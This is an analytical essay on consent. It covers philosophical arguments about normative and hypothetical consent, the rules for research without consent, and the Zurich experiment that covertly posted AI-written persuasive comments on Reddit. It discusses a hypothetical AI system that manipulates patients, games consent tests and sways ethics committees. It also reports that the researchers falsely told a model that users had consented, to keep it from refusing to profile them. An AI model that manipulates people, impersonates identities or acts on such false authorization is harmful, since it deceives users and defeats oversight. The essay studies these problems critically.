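Hagemeier (2022), in *The Nullity of Non-Consent Revisited*, argues that authority wouldn't follow even if people had a duty to consent. Suppose Tony, a mobster, forces a man at gunpoint to join his gang. The man's agreement is null, and it makes sense to treat him as if he had refused, because he wanted to refuse. Another man joins gladly. His agreement is also null, because he agreed to something immoral, but it would be odd to treat him as if he had refused. His agreement just has no effect. A wrongful refusal is like the second man's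 agreement, because the problem is what the person chose, not that someone forced her. So her refusal should have no effect, but it shouldn't count as consent. Hagemeier takes up the philosopher Thomas Christiano's suggestion that one might at least be allowed to ask again in such a case.

Hagemeier's other objection is that a duty to consent isn't needed to explain the duty to obey. Joe would be wrong to refuse consent because people are hurt and the flight attendant knows how to help them, but those facts alone seem to give him a duty to obey her. Enoch also thinks normative consent is especially open to this objection, because Estlund asks what people would choose if they chose rightly, and the answer already depends on moral reasons.

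Estlund replies that whether a person would be wrong to refuse a new authority is a different question from whether she is already under one. Suppose a driver asks his passenger to follow his requests about looking after the car. Refusing might be rude enough to be wrong, even if he had no authority over her before he asked. The example shows that the two questions are different, but it doesn't show that the driver gains authority if she rudely says no, which is the point in dispute.

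Frank raises a related dilemma. Consent is superfluous if a duty already settles exactly what someone must do, but if the duty leaves her some choice, she may be free to consent to something else. A man who has promised to lend his neighbours one garden tool a month must lend something, but it need not be the hedge trimmer. This is a serious problem for institutions that approve particular projects. Even if patients have a duty to support medical research, they could fulfil it by donating blood, money or time, so refusing a given trial wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

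Edmundson (2011) argues that theories like Estlund's don't share enough of the virtues of real consent to justify political obligation. In one example, a destitute man asks a wealthy passerby for the five-dollar bill in his hand so that he can buy food. The wealthy man refuses, which is very wrong. The destitute man's need might justify taking the money, but nobody would say that the wealthy man had given it to him. Estlund agrees, and replies that if the money counted as a gift, the new owner would be permitted to do things to the old one, such as physically stopping him from taking it back. Normative consent doesn't permit such things. The reply protects Estlund's theory of authority, but it confirms that institutions can't use the theory to justify taking or imposing things.

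Estlund also grants that actual consent has effects that normative consent lacks. A person who agrees to help a friend move house, and to do as the friend says, deserves some gratitude for agreeing, but someone who merely ought to have agreed does not. An institution that relies on normative consent therefore shouldn't describe the people under it as volunteers.

### When the persuader predicts the answer

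The patient with the irregular heartbeat is awake and has agreed to the blood thinner, but the system could have gotten her to agree to anything. A hospital committee might instead ask whether she would have agreed under fair conditions, but someone then has to define those conditions. Asking what she would say after discussing the drug with the system doesn't help, because the system could lead her to any answer. Asking what she would say if fully informed isn't much better, because her answer may still depend on which of several balanced explanations she hears.

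The committee could require her answer to be stable. She would have to accept the drug whether she heard first about strokes or about bleeding, and whether her doctor was keen or cautious. This better test would exclude proposals that she would accept only if they were presented in a particular way. But it requires many predictions about one woman, and the system that has read years of her messages may be the only way to get them. The system would then be supplying the evidence for its own proposal, and the patient would find it hard to dispute a prediction about conversations that never happened.

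Enoch's emphasis on commitments helps to some extent. He imagines a weak-willed Christian Scientist, as devout as any other, who would ask for blood if he woke up and found himself dying. Enoch isn't sure what doctors should do if the man stays unconscious, but is inclined to think that both the man's faith and the request he would make carry some weight. Similarly, a very persuasive system could get almost anyone to agree to something that conflicts with what she cares about. A committee that considered the patient's commitments would give less weight to the fact that she could easily be persuaded to say yes.

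But a system with enough time could also change her commitments, including her wish to keep them. It could do this gradually, through advice that seemed harmless each time. Enoch also suggests that people might not want the state to diagnose which of their commitments are deep, and they would have at least as much reason to object to a machine doing it.

The patient's agreement was in doubt because the decision might not really have been hers, and even a perfect prediction of what she would decide doesn't give the committee a decision she made herself. If she refuses the drug, a prediction that she would have accepted it under other conditions gives nobody permission to override her. The prediction is more useful when she can't be asked, for example if she has a stroke and the doctors have to guess what she would have wanted.

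A persuasive system could also exploit normative consent. Although persuading a person doesn't change what she ought to have done, someone has to judge whether refusing would be wrong, and the system may be able to out-argue whoever that is. It would have the features that support the flight attendant's authority, since it would know more than anyone else and be well placed to help. It could argue, perhaps sincerely, that patients will die if people don't follow its directions. If that were enough, the most capable system would have authority over everyone, including people who refused.

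Estlund has two ways to resist this. He denies that a task's importance is enough to create a duty to obey. If someone's religion is true, a temple to their god might be enormously valuable, but strangers needn't follow orders to help build it. He also holds that a political justification must be acceptable to every point of view that meets certain moral standards. He uses this requirement to argue against giving educated people extra votes. They might seem likely to govern better, but it's reasonable to worry that education might also come with harmful biases nobody has detected. People could reasonably have the same worry about a machine whose judgement they can't check.

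Hagemeier's weaker view of nullity, on which a null refusal only means that the institution may ask again, would also be dangerous here. Asking again helps an ordinary committee little, but it would let a system that can persuade almost anyone turn most refusals into consent.

### Fixing the conditions beforehand

A legislature or ethics board could set the conditions for hypothetical consent before the system proposes anything. It could specify which facts people must have, how long they would have to think, whom they could consult and how many different explanations their agreement would have to survive. This would stop the system from picking whichever conditions suited each proposal. It would work only if the legislature or board set the conditions without the system's help, including its advice on which conditions people would consider fair.

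A fixed test has its own weakness because the system can study it. If the system can predict how people would respond under the written conditions, it can compare a million possible proposals and put forward only those that pass. Many of these might be good proposals that people would accept on reflection, but others might pass because the board overlooked something. For example, the board might have required a week for reflection without requiring anyone to mention a cheaper drug.

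Instead of relying on the system's predictions, the board could also put the proposal to several hundred people who have never dealt with the system, under the conditions the board has written down, and see how many accept. The answers would be real but would come from other people, so they would be good evidence of whether a typical patient would take a blood thinner, and much weaker evidence about a patient who cares unusually little about living longer.

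Conditions that seem fair now may not seem fair in twenty years. David Copp, another of Estlund's critics, finds some plausibility in the idea that an arrangement is legitimate if everyone actually agrees to it. Estlund rejects the idea because people's views change, and he sees no reason to hold a middle-aged citizen to a justification she accepted in college. The same goes for a test of hypothetical consent that her representatives approved when she was young, so the board would have to revise the test from time to time. The board could schedule these revisions in advance and keep the system out of the discussion, but by then its members may have been taking the system's advice for years.

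## Ethics committees that approve research without consent

Ethics committees can already approve research without participants' consent if they decide that the study meets general conditions set in advance, usually by regulators. American law has separate conditions for studies that carry minimal risk and for trials on people whose lives are in danger and who cannot consent.

### Low-risk studies

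*The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* (Largent, Joffe and colleagues, 2024) lists what a committee must find and document before it waives consent under the Common Rule, the American federal policy on research with human participants. *Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* (Siriwardana, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) gives a flu vaccine trial as an example of research under a waiver. The trial's researchers gave residents of some American nursing homes a high-dose vaccine and residents of others the standard dose. The trial covered 823 homes and 92,269 residents.

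1. The research involves no more than minimal risk. Here both vaccines already had a licence.
2. The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver. They assigned whole homes to one vaccine or the other, and asking residents one by one would have badly biased the comparison.
3. If the study uses identifiable records or samples, anonymous ones would not do. Researchers might need names, for example, to match vaccinations to hospital stays.
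4. The waiver will not harm the participants' rights and welfare.
5. Where appropriate, the researchers will give participants more information afterwards.

The high-dose vaccine reduced hospital admissions for respiratory illness, so the residents' unknowing participation produced something useful.

Sometimes researchers can tell people about a study but can't offer them a choice. One hospital compared staffing its intensive care unit at night with and without a senior specialist in the building, assigning the two arrangements at random in blocks of seven nights. No patient could opt out, because each night's staffing applied to the whole unit. Under a full waiver of consent, people probably won't even know they are in a study. Largent and colleagues cite a review of pragmatic trials (trials that test treatments in ordinary care) published between 2014 and 2019, in which about 8.8 per cent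 waived consent for at least part of the trial. The number is growing.

Researchers who don't ask for consent also lose the warning that refusals would have given them. In an American trial called TiME, some dialysis clinics gave new patients sessions of at least four and a quarter hours, when the average was expected to be about three and a half. Patients received written information, but nobody sought their consent. Many were reluctant to stay on the machine longer than others at the same clinic, and the trial stopped early because too few people kept to the longer sessions. The researchers concluded that consulting patients more beforehand might have improved the trial's design.

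As with identifiable medical records, the committee is overriding any claim the patients have, not waiving it. Minimal risk makes that easier to justify, and the practicability condition stops researchers from skipping consent just to save themselves trouble. This reasoning is fairly convincing for the choice between two flu vaccines, but weaker for an extra 45 minutes on dialysis three times a week. The extra time may be safe, but it is a real imposition.

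### Fourteen sets of rules

Siriwardana and colleagues compared fourteen sets of rules on waiving consent outside emergencies. One is international, one comes from the European Union and twelve are national.

| Condition for a waiver | How many of the 14 include it |
|---|---|
| The research would not be feasible otherwise | 14 |
| The research poses no more than minimal risk | 14 |
| Researchers give participants information afterwards | 9 |
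| The research has important social value | 4 (another 7 require this of clinical research generally) |
| There is no reason to think participants would have refused | 1 (Australia) |
| The patient has no strong preference between the treatments | 1 (a British draft) |

The rules differ more on feasibility than the table suggests. Under the international guidelines, inconvenience alone does not justify a waiver. The British draft, from 2014, is looser. Its test is whether the normal process would impose "a disproportionate burden in terms of time and resources". Japan's rules also allow a waiver if seeking consent would significantly undermine the value of the research. The European Union's rule covers only trials that assign treatments to whole groups, and it provides for obtaining consent "by simplified means" rather than doing without it. A study that would merely be expensive to run with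 consent might therefore qualify under the British draft but not under the international guidelines.

The term "minimal risk" is also open to interpretation. Twelve of the fourteen define it, and they agree that harm must be unlikely and small. But some definitions count only the risk that the research adds to the patient's ordinary care. Under those definitions, a trial comparing two standard treatments for a deadly disease can pose minimal risk, because the patients would have received one of them anyway.

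Australia's extra condition is a mild form of hypothetical consent. It requires that there be "no known or likely reason" to think people wouldn't have agreed, which researchers can meet quite easily if they haven't asked anyone. They don't need evidence that people would have agreed.

### Why emergency trials need their own exception

A drug that helps blood to clot might save a crash victim who is bleeding heavily, but it might also cause a dangerous clot. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011) says that trials of this kind exceed the minimal-risk limit of the ordinary consent waiver. If that were the only waiver, doctors could test such drugs only on people well enough to consent, who may respond differently.

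The FDA created a separate exception for emergency research in 1996, in section 50.24 of its regulations. As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* lists no amendments since then. A committee can use the exception only if a licensed doctor who has no part in the trial agrees that the trial meets the conditions.

The committee first checks that the patients are in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. They must also be too ill to consent, the treatment must start before researchers could get consent from a legal representative, and researchers must have no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. Researchers cannot predict which drivers will crash, for example, but surgeons might be able to ask patients for consent before an operation that carries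 a high risk of stroke.

The trial must also offer patients a prospect of direct benefit. Animal studies and other early evidence must support that prospect, and the risks must be reasonable given how ill the patients are and how well standard treatment works. This condition replaces the minimal-risk requirement, so researchers may expose patients to serious danger, but only if those patients are already in danger and might benefit from the treatment.

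The trial must also be impracticable to run without the exception. If researchers could learn the same thing from stroke patients who are awake, they have to study those patients instead of comatose ones. The plan must state how soon the treatment has to start to work, and researchers must commit to trying to reach a legal representative within that time and, where feasible, asking for consent. If they can't reach one, they must try to find another family member and ask whether that person objects. Only a legal representative can consent for the patient, but an objection from any relative keeps the patient out of the trial.

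Finally, the committee must make sure the researchers consult the communities where the trial will take place and from which its patients will come. The researchers must publish their plans, including the risks and expected benefits, before the trial starts, and publish the results after it ends. An independent committee must monitor the data as they come in. Patients, or their representatives or relatives, must hear about the trial as soon as feasible and may end the patient's participation without penalty.

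The FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996), which announced the rule, answers about 90 public comments. Most supported the rule, but 16 opposed it, and some of those compared it to radiation experiments on unwitting Americans and to research in Nazi Germany. One commenter argued that a placebo can never be necessary to save a patient's life. The FDA replied that in virtually all such trials every patient gets standard care and some also get the new treatment. A patient who gets only standard care is no worse off than if there had been no trial. That is a good answer about her welfare, but it doesn't show that she would agree to have her treatment chosen at random.

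Other commenters wanted the FDA to recognize "deferred consent", in which researchers treat patients first and ask for their consent later. FDA officials refused to call this consent, because a person who hears about a treatment afterwards had no chance to prevent it. She can leave the trial, but she can't remove the data that researchers have already collected, which the FDA wants in order to judge whether the product is safe.

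Canada's rules are similar. *Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials* (Peddle, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that compares whole blood with separate blood components for badly injured patients on their way to hospital. Paramedics put a bracelet with the study's web address on the patient, a letter goes with the hospital chart, and another letter follows after about a month. The researchers call this an opt-out, but the patient can opt out only of future data collection, since she has had the blood by then. The researchers have a strong reason not to wait, because a hospital study linked each minute's delay in transfusion to 5 per cent higher odds of death in patients with massive bleeding.

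### Consulting the community

Community consultation lets people who resemble the future patients hear about a trial and raise objections, and the committee must take their views into account before deciding. Consultation is not consent, and under the FDA guidance a community's leaders cannot agree on behalf of its members. If the committee approves the trial over the opposition of part of the community, the guidance says it should record its reasons.

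Consultation can improve a study. In an American trial of care after strokes, former patients worried that the information sheet made ordinary care sound inferior, which might discourage people who were recovering. They helped revise it until they were satisfied. Largent and colleagues want researchers to consult patients before low-risk studies as well, partly because researchers who have to defend a plan in public may design it more carefully. They also describe a panel of people with dementia and their carers. Nearly all of them thought waivers could sometimes be appropriate, but the panel wanted a say in which questions researchers studied and how.

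Consultation can be thin even when researchers put a lot of effort into it. *Interactive Media-Based Approach for an Exception From Informed Consent Trial* (Stephens, Carroll-Ledbetter and colleagues, 2024) reports on the largest American campaign so far, at the first 52 American sites of TAP, a trial of a clotting treatment for injured patients with major bleeding. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram reached 11.8 million people, the trial's websites had 144,197 views, and 17,206 people filled in all or part of a survey. But at a typical site only 38 people attended the online meetings, and the page explaining how to opt out had 12 views.

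All 52 sites received approval. The regulations don't specify how many people researchers must reach or how many of them must be willing to take part, so it is hard to know what result would have led the committee to refuse.

### What people say about being enrolled

The TAP survey asked people whether they would want to be in the study if they were severely injured and needed transfusions, "even though you couldn't give consent". It added that researchers would still seek consent for continued participation once the patient was stable. Of the respondents, 60.6 per cent said yes, 15.2 per cent said no, and 21.1 per cent didn't know. When asked about a family member, 55.8 per cent said yes.

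Far more people, 88 per cent, thought the study should take place in their community. Many therefore supported the trial without being willing to say they wanted to be in it. Stephens and colleagues suggest that people may put their own freedom before the community's good, or that they may have warmed to the trial as they answered the questions.

The most common reason people gave for their concerns, at 38.2 per cent, was that patients should not lose the right to consent for themselves. Stephens and colleagues take this as a sign that people misunderstood the question or that it was poorly worded, since it stipulated that the patients couldn't consent. But a person can understand that she would be unconscious and still think that researchers should leave her out of experiments for that reason.

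Most of the respondents had followed an advertisement to a website and chosen to fill in a survey, so they may not be typical. Two other surveys used better samples but asked different questions. In Canada, a polling firm asked 1,000 adults, weighted to match the census, about alternatives to ordinary consent in emergency trauma research. Peddle and colleagues report that 40 per cent found the alternatives acceptable, 36 per cent said it depended on factors such as the risk and the severity of the injury, and 23 per cent were opposed.

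Bentzer, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Towards Clinical Research in Acute Illness*, found more enthusiasm in Sweden. They surveyed 2,086 people from a randomly recruited panel, about half in 2020 and half in 2023. One scenario described research that had to start before anyone could consult a relative, and 82 per cent said they would definitely or probably take part. However, half the people invited did not respond, and the scenario was general, whereas the TAP survey named a particular trial. Bentzer and colleagues also cite earlier surveys in various countries that found acceptance ranging from 50 to 96 per cent, depending on how risky the research seemed.

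When asked who should speak for them, about 81 per cent of Swedes chose a close relative, and fewer than 1 per cent chose a lawyer or similar representative. Swedish law nevertheless requires a court to appoint a representative, and the appointment takes far too long in an emergency.

People enrolled in trials without prior consent tend to approve of it, but researchers have trouble reaching the ones most likely to complain. For *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues (2026) wrote to survivors and relatives from a Dutch trial of machine-supported resuscitation after cardiac arrest. Of the 32 who replied, 26 thought it had been appropriate to enrol the patient without asking first, and three disagreed. Seven said they hadn't been aware of the trial. Fifty-seven patients had died before anyone could ask for consent,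 and the researchers managed to approach the relatives of only 8 of them.

In a North American trial, hospitals tested a way of handling the umbilical cord in newborns who were limp at birth, and asked the parents afterwards for permission to keep collecting data. *Parental Perspectives on a Trial Using Waived Informed Consent at Birth* (Katheria, Schmolzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 92 per cent of the parents who answered a survey found this approach acceptable. Only 121 of 1,074 answered, and the researchers had not contacted parents who had refused or whose baby had died. The parents were also agreeing with a fairly narrow statement, that it was acceptable to be approached after the delivery. The paper cites an Irish survey in which 76 per cent of parents opposed waivers and a Canadian one in which 93 per cent opposed asking for consent after the treatment. None of those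 parents had been in a trial with a waiver. Taking part in one may make parents more accepting of waivers, or parents who accept them may be more likely to answer the survey.

### The people who would have refused

Suppose 1,000 badly injured patients arrive at hospitals in the TAP trial with the same views as the survey's respondents. About 606 would want to be in the trial, 152 would not, and most of the rest wouldn't know, but the doctors couldn't tell which patients were in which group.

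The 606 people who were willing can't give permission for the other 394. Each person has her own claim against being given an experimental drug, and other people's willingness doesn't waive it. If it did, a large enough majority would make it permissible to enrol someone who had refused, which the rules forbid. Under the FDA guidance, researchers must leave out a patient who declines, even if she is too ill to give proper consent.

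A survey can still be useful evidence. If 90 per cent of people would refuse, a committee should conclude that the trial would wrong nearly every participant, or at least that the committee has misjudged what patients care about. If 5 per cent would refuse, the risk of wronging any given patient is smaller, but enrolling those 5 per cent still needs a justification that doesn't rest on anyone's agreement.

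In 1996, the FDA considered a similar problem raised by the Indian Health Service, which provides health care to Native Americans. The service pointed out that researchers may fail to get a relative's consent because the family has no telephone, or because it distrusts researchers and says no. The service thought a waiver might be fair in the first case but not in the second, where it would mostly enrol people against their will in communities with good reason for distrust. FDA officials agreed, and wrote that they would not consider a rule that waived consent where people would refuse if asked. But every large emergency trial without consent enrols some individuals who would have refused.

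The best defence of approving research without consent is that surgeons also operate on unconscious strangers, a few of whom would have refused. The comparison is incomplete because a surgeon picks the treatment she thinks best for her patient, while a trial assigns treatment by chance, partly for the sake of future patients. The requirement of direct benefit reduces this difference but does not eliminate it.

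Opt-outs help because people who would refuse can identify themselves by wearing a bracelet or carrying a card, and paramedics who find it must leave them out of the study. Bentzer and colleagues think an opt-out is imperative, given that about a fifth of Swedes were not positive about taking part. Yet the FDA doesn't require trials to offer one and leaves the decision to each committee.

Few people use opt-outs. About 2,600 respondents to the TAP survey said they wouldn't want to be in the trial, but the researchers received only four requests to opt out. Most people reasonably expect not to be in a serious accident soon, and opting out means wearing a bracelet for years, which is a nuisance. It would be a mistake to count everyone who doesn't opt out as willing. An opt-out protects people who hear about the trial in time and object strongly enough to act, but most objectors can still be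 enrolled.

### Different committees, different answers

A patient's chance of being in a study without her consent also depends on which committee reviews it. Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed three exercises, in each of which several English committees reviewed the same study. One of the studies was a trial in premature babies that used opt-out consent, enrolling babies unless their parents objected. The researchers sent it to twelve committees, which didn't know they were part of a comparison. Nine eventually approved it. The other three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent unethical, and two of them thought it wrong for any randomized trial.

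In another exercise, fifteen committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections. Nine gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one, and it wasn't clear from the minutes why they differed. Together they raised 130 different concerns, only eight of which came up in more than half the committees. Trace and Kolstoe calculated that concerns shared by more than half the committees made up, on average, 23 per cent of each committee's concerns about the herbal trial, 35 per cent for a study of sleeping boxes for babies and 32 per cent for the trial in premature babies.

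Some of this is harmless. Committees spend much of their time on the wording of information sheets, and in the herbal and sleeping-box exercises they couldn't question the researchers as they normally would. Reasonable people also disagree about opt-out consent. But if a committee's approval is supposed to make it permissible to enrol a baby, it is awkward that a quarter of the committees thought approval didn't do this.

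Inconsistency also helps researchers who can apply to more than one committee. If each committee independently had a three in four chance of approving a study, a researcher who could apply to three and needed only one approval would have a 1 − (1/4)³, or about 98 per cent, chance of success. The American emergency rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations, guards against this by requiring a committee that rejects an emergency trial to give its reasons in writing. The company behind the trial must pass those reasons on to the FDA and to any other committee that reviews the same or a very similar trial.

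### Whether committees prevent harm

Committees might protect people well or badly, however consistent they are. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review published up to 2014. None was a controlled trial of review procedures. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of committees' decisions, but none of these defined the terms in a measurable way. About three-quarters examined administration, such as how long approval took, and only seven studied research participants. One of the few that followed projects over several years, at a British committee in the 1970s, found that 43 per cent of approved projects had finished and 20 per cent had been abandoned.

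Nobody has a simple figure for the harm that committees prevent, because it is hard to measure. When a committee rejects a dangerous trial, there are no injuries to count. When it demands changes, nobody runs the original version for comparison. Researchers may also drop reckless ideas because they expect a committee to object, and those ideas never appear in any record. Most research with human participants legally needs review, so there are few unreviewed studies to compare, and serious injuries are rare enough that a comparison would have to be very large. A full account would also include the patients who suffered because a committee delayed or blocked a useful treatment.

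Regulators could test parts of the process, for example by randomly assigning applications with planted errors to different review procedures and comparing how many errors each procedure catches. Without such evidence, the case for committees rests mostly on the reasonable idea that researchers shouldn't be the only judges of the risks they impose on others.

### High-risk and irreversible acts by an AI system

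Some of what a hospital's AI system might do without consent would fit the low-risk waiver well. Siriwardana and colleagues describe an American trial in which health centres sent some patients a home test for bowel cancer, with reminders by letter, call and text message. Of these patients, 82.2 per cent completed the screening, against 37.3 per cent of those who got usual care. Asking for consent first would have spoiled the comparison. A system that tested two reminder schedules would be a similar case, since patients can ignore a text message. But the argument that asking first would spoil the study applies to almost any study of persuasion, including the one in which Zurich researchers secretly tested AI-written arguments on Reddit users.

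The waiver doesn't cover the blood thinner. The system's developer might argue that valid consent is infeasible because any agreement the system obtains is suspect. If committees accepted this, a system could avoid asking people for consent by becoming better at manipulating them. The FDA's approach to practicability suggests instead looking for another way to get consent before giving up on it. A doctor who doesn't rely on the system could ask the patient. Even if no such doctor existed, the risk of bleeding would rule out a waiver.

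The emergency exception permits high risks, but it is a poor model for acts that affect whole populations. Suppose an AI system proposes to release genetically altered mosquitoes that would spread through a region and wipe out the species that carries malaria. The residents are conscious, and some of them object. Many would gain little because they are already well protected against malaria. No one could withdraw. A drug given in an emergency trial can't be taken back either, but if it is killing people, the monitoring committee can stop the trial before more patients receive it. Once the mosquitoes have spread, stopping the release would no longer protect the residents.

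Committees also depend on what applicants tell them. In the trial in premature babies, ten of the twelve committees asked the researchers for a written response, and eight of those ten then approved the trial. Review ought to work this way if the answers are good, but a system that could write a convincing answer to any objection could win approval even if its answers were bad. It could also sway public consultation. A single university centre designed the TAP advertisements, websites and surveys for every site. If a persuasive system ran such a campaign, a high yes rate would be weak evidence of what people wanted, so somebody else would have to run it.

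The American rule allows for urgency, but the committee gives its approval before any patient arrives. By then it has examined a particular treatment for a particular condition, the researchers have consulted the public, and the monitors are in place. Doctors who think of a different experiment while a patient is bleeding can't use that approval for it. A defender of AI systems might argue that a fast-moving disaster, such as a new epidemic, is an emergency for everybody and leaves no time to ask for consent. Under the American standard, a committee could authorize an AI system in advance to take specified steps in a specified kind of crisis, with people standing by who could stop it. A system that asked for new powers during the crisis would have to meet the conditions all over again.

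## The Zurich experiment on covert AI persuasion

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion by posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. They told nobody on the forum, arguing that asking people first would spoil the study. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. An author whose view shifts gives the commenter a "delta", a symbol acknowledging the change.

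### What the researchers did

*Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers' anonymous draft paper, describes the method. They assigned each new post at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** language models saw only the post's title and text.
- **Personalization:** the models also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments.
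- **Community Aligned:** a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas wrote in the forum's usual style.

For each post, the software produced 16 replies, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content. An account that looked like an ordinary member's then posted the winning reply, typically about 15 minutes after the original post.

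Many of these accounts used false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments from accounts posing as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man who criticized Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released. They used a language model to code the comments and found that 42.9 per cent claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, an ethnicity or an experience of trauma.

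The researchers measured persuasion by the share of comments that earned a delta.

| Who wrote the comment | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, Personalization | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, Community Aligned | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI therefore did three to six times as well as the forum's members. Personal profiles made little or no difference to its results.

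These figures probably overstate the AI's advantage. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded every post that was later deleted, which left 478. If people who hadn't changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the rates are too high. Assuming three groups of equal size, the AI earned about 70 deltas on the remaining posts. Even if it had earned none on the deleted posts, its rate would have been between 6 and 7 per cent, about twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or just under 8 per cent.

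A delta is also a loose measure of persuasion. A poster can award one for a small concession, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’*, point out that the researchers didn't control for bots and trolls, so the AI may sometimes have been persuading other AI. Because so many comments included invented experiences, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from good arguments rather than lies.

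### What the ethics committee did

According to the researchers' draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university describes only a review and advice. By its account, reported in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), a committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the study in April 2024, as one of four in a project on using AI to reduce political polarization. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. A magazine report in the AI Incident Database gives a much later date, with the ethics board hearing of the study only the month before the report.

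The researchers described the review differently, claiming that the committee had approved the approach and acknowledged that prior consent was impractical (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*).

The University of Zurich's rules help explain how both sides could describe the same review so differently. Swiss law requires ethics approval for research on disease and the human body, but generally not for studies of how healthy people think. Under the *UZH Policy on the Ethical Review of Research Projects Involving Human Subjects* (2018), the manager of such a study could decide whether to seek a review, though funders and journals often insist on one. The policy lists deliberate deception and unaware participants among the features that can harm people, but doesn't require a review of studies that have them. A review can end in a negative ruling,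 after which researchers may redesign the study and apply again. Nobody has reported a negative ruling in this case, so the researchers could call the outcome an approval, but they left out the advice that came with it.

The committee advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules, but the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, so no one could have run this experiment there and complied. Either the committee hadn't looked up the rule, or it was in effect telling the researchers to run the experiment elsewhere.

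The committee may not have reviewed the experiment that took place. According to Alpert and Adams, the committee had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers then switched to arguments based on guesses about each user without seeking approval. The forum's moderators made the same complaint.

### A false statement of consent

The researchers also lied to one of their own models by telling it that the users had consented. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* published the instructions for this model, which guessed users' personal details. In them, the researchers wrote that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. The Week's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations* quotes Matt Hodgkinson of the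 Directory of Open Access Journals, who found it ironic that the researchers had needed to lie to the model.

The researchers presumably told the model that the users had consented because it might otherwise refuse to profile strangers. It might have complied anyway, but it had no way to discover the lie because the researchers supplied both the posting history and the claim about consent. A rule that an AI system may act only with authorization gives little protection if the system takes the requester's word that authorization was given.

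A half-true statement would have been harder to catch. The researchers could have told the model that an ethics committee had approved the study, which they apparently believed. To find the problem, the system would have needed the committee's own record, through a channel the researchers couldn't edit, and evidence of whether they had followed the committee's advice.

### The researchers' defence

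The researchers argued that society urgently needs to know how well AI can persuade people outside a laboratory. Earlier experiments had often used paid volunteers who knew they were in a study. In remarks that Ho quotes, the researchers said that such experiments can't show how people behave when they are "unaware of persuasive attempts", as they would be if a malicious group were posting the comments. They also called their activity negligible, at 10 to 15 posts a day in a forum that averaged 7,000. They had picked a forum where people ask for arguments against their own views.

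This is a serious defence of not telling individual users, since someone who knows that a particular comment comes from a machine will probably read it differently. But it doesn't justify failing to ask the moderators, who could have given permission without alerting everyone else. The moderators said they would have declined. That would have ruled out the study on their forum, but a likely refusal is no reason not to ask. The researchers could also have invited members to agree to receive some AI-written replies at unspecified times over the next few months. Those members would have been more suspicious than usual, so the results would have been less realistic, though still more realistic than those from a laboratory.

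The researchers could have used other methods. OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, with recruited testers judging the arguments. That method measures what people say about an argument, and the Zurich design added a test of whether the argument changes the mind of someone who cares about the question. The invented identities are much harder to defend. They made the results less informative if the aim was to learn how well AI argues. If the researchers instead wanted to imitate a malicious campaign, lying was part of the test, but then they were doing to the forum's members what they were warning about.

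### Objections from moderators and ethicists

The moderators complained mainly about manipulation. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, they said that they often help researchers who approach them first, but that this team had manipulated members instead of just observing them. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told Ho that he felt violated, though he thought the researchers meant well.

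Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent was low risk. The researchers said none of their comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. A member with a disabled child might have read that and taken it for another member's sincere opinion.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst set out what she would have looked for in the experiment. Her conditions for doing without consent are much like those for a low-risk waiver, but she would also have let participants withdraw their data afterwards and required the moderators' permission, as a researcher would ask a school before studying it. She thought the account posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study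 out of the low-risk category, but admitted that as a committee member she might not have foreseen it.

*Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) compares experiments like this one with medical challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately expose healthy volunteers to a disease. The volunteers knowingly agree to the exposure, and researchers must also control the risk that volunteers infect others. The Reddit experiment also exposed third parties, because everyone who read a thread saw the AI's comments, not only the post's author, whose mind the researchers wanted to change.

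The forum may also have suffered. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Other members could have had this complaint even if every author had agreed to take part. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future rules may need to require consultation with communities and ban impersonation in places meant for debate.

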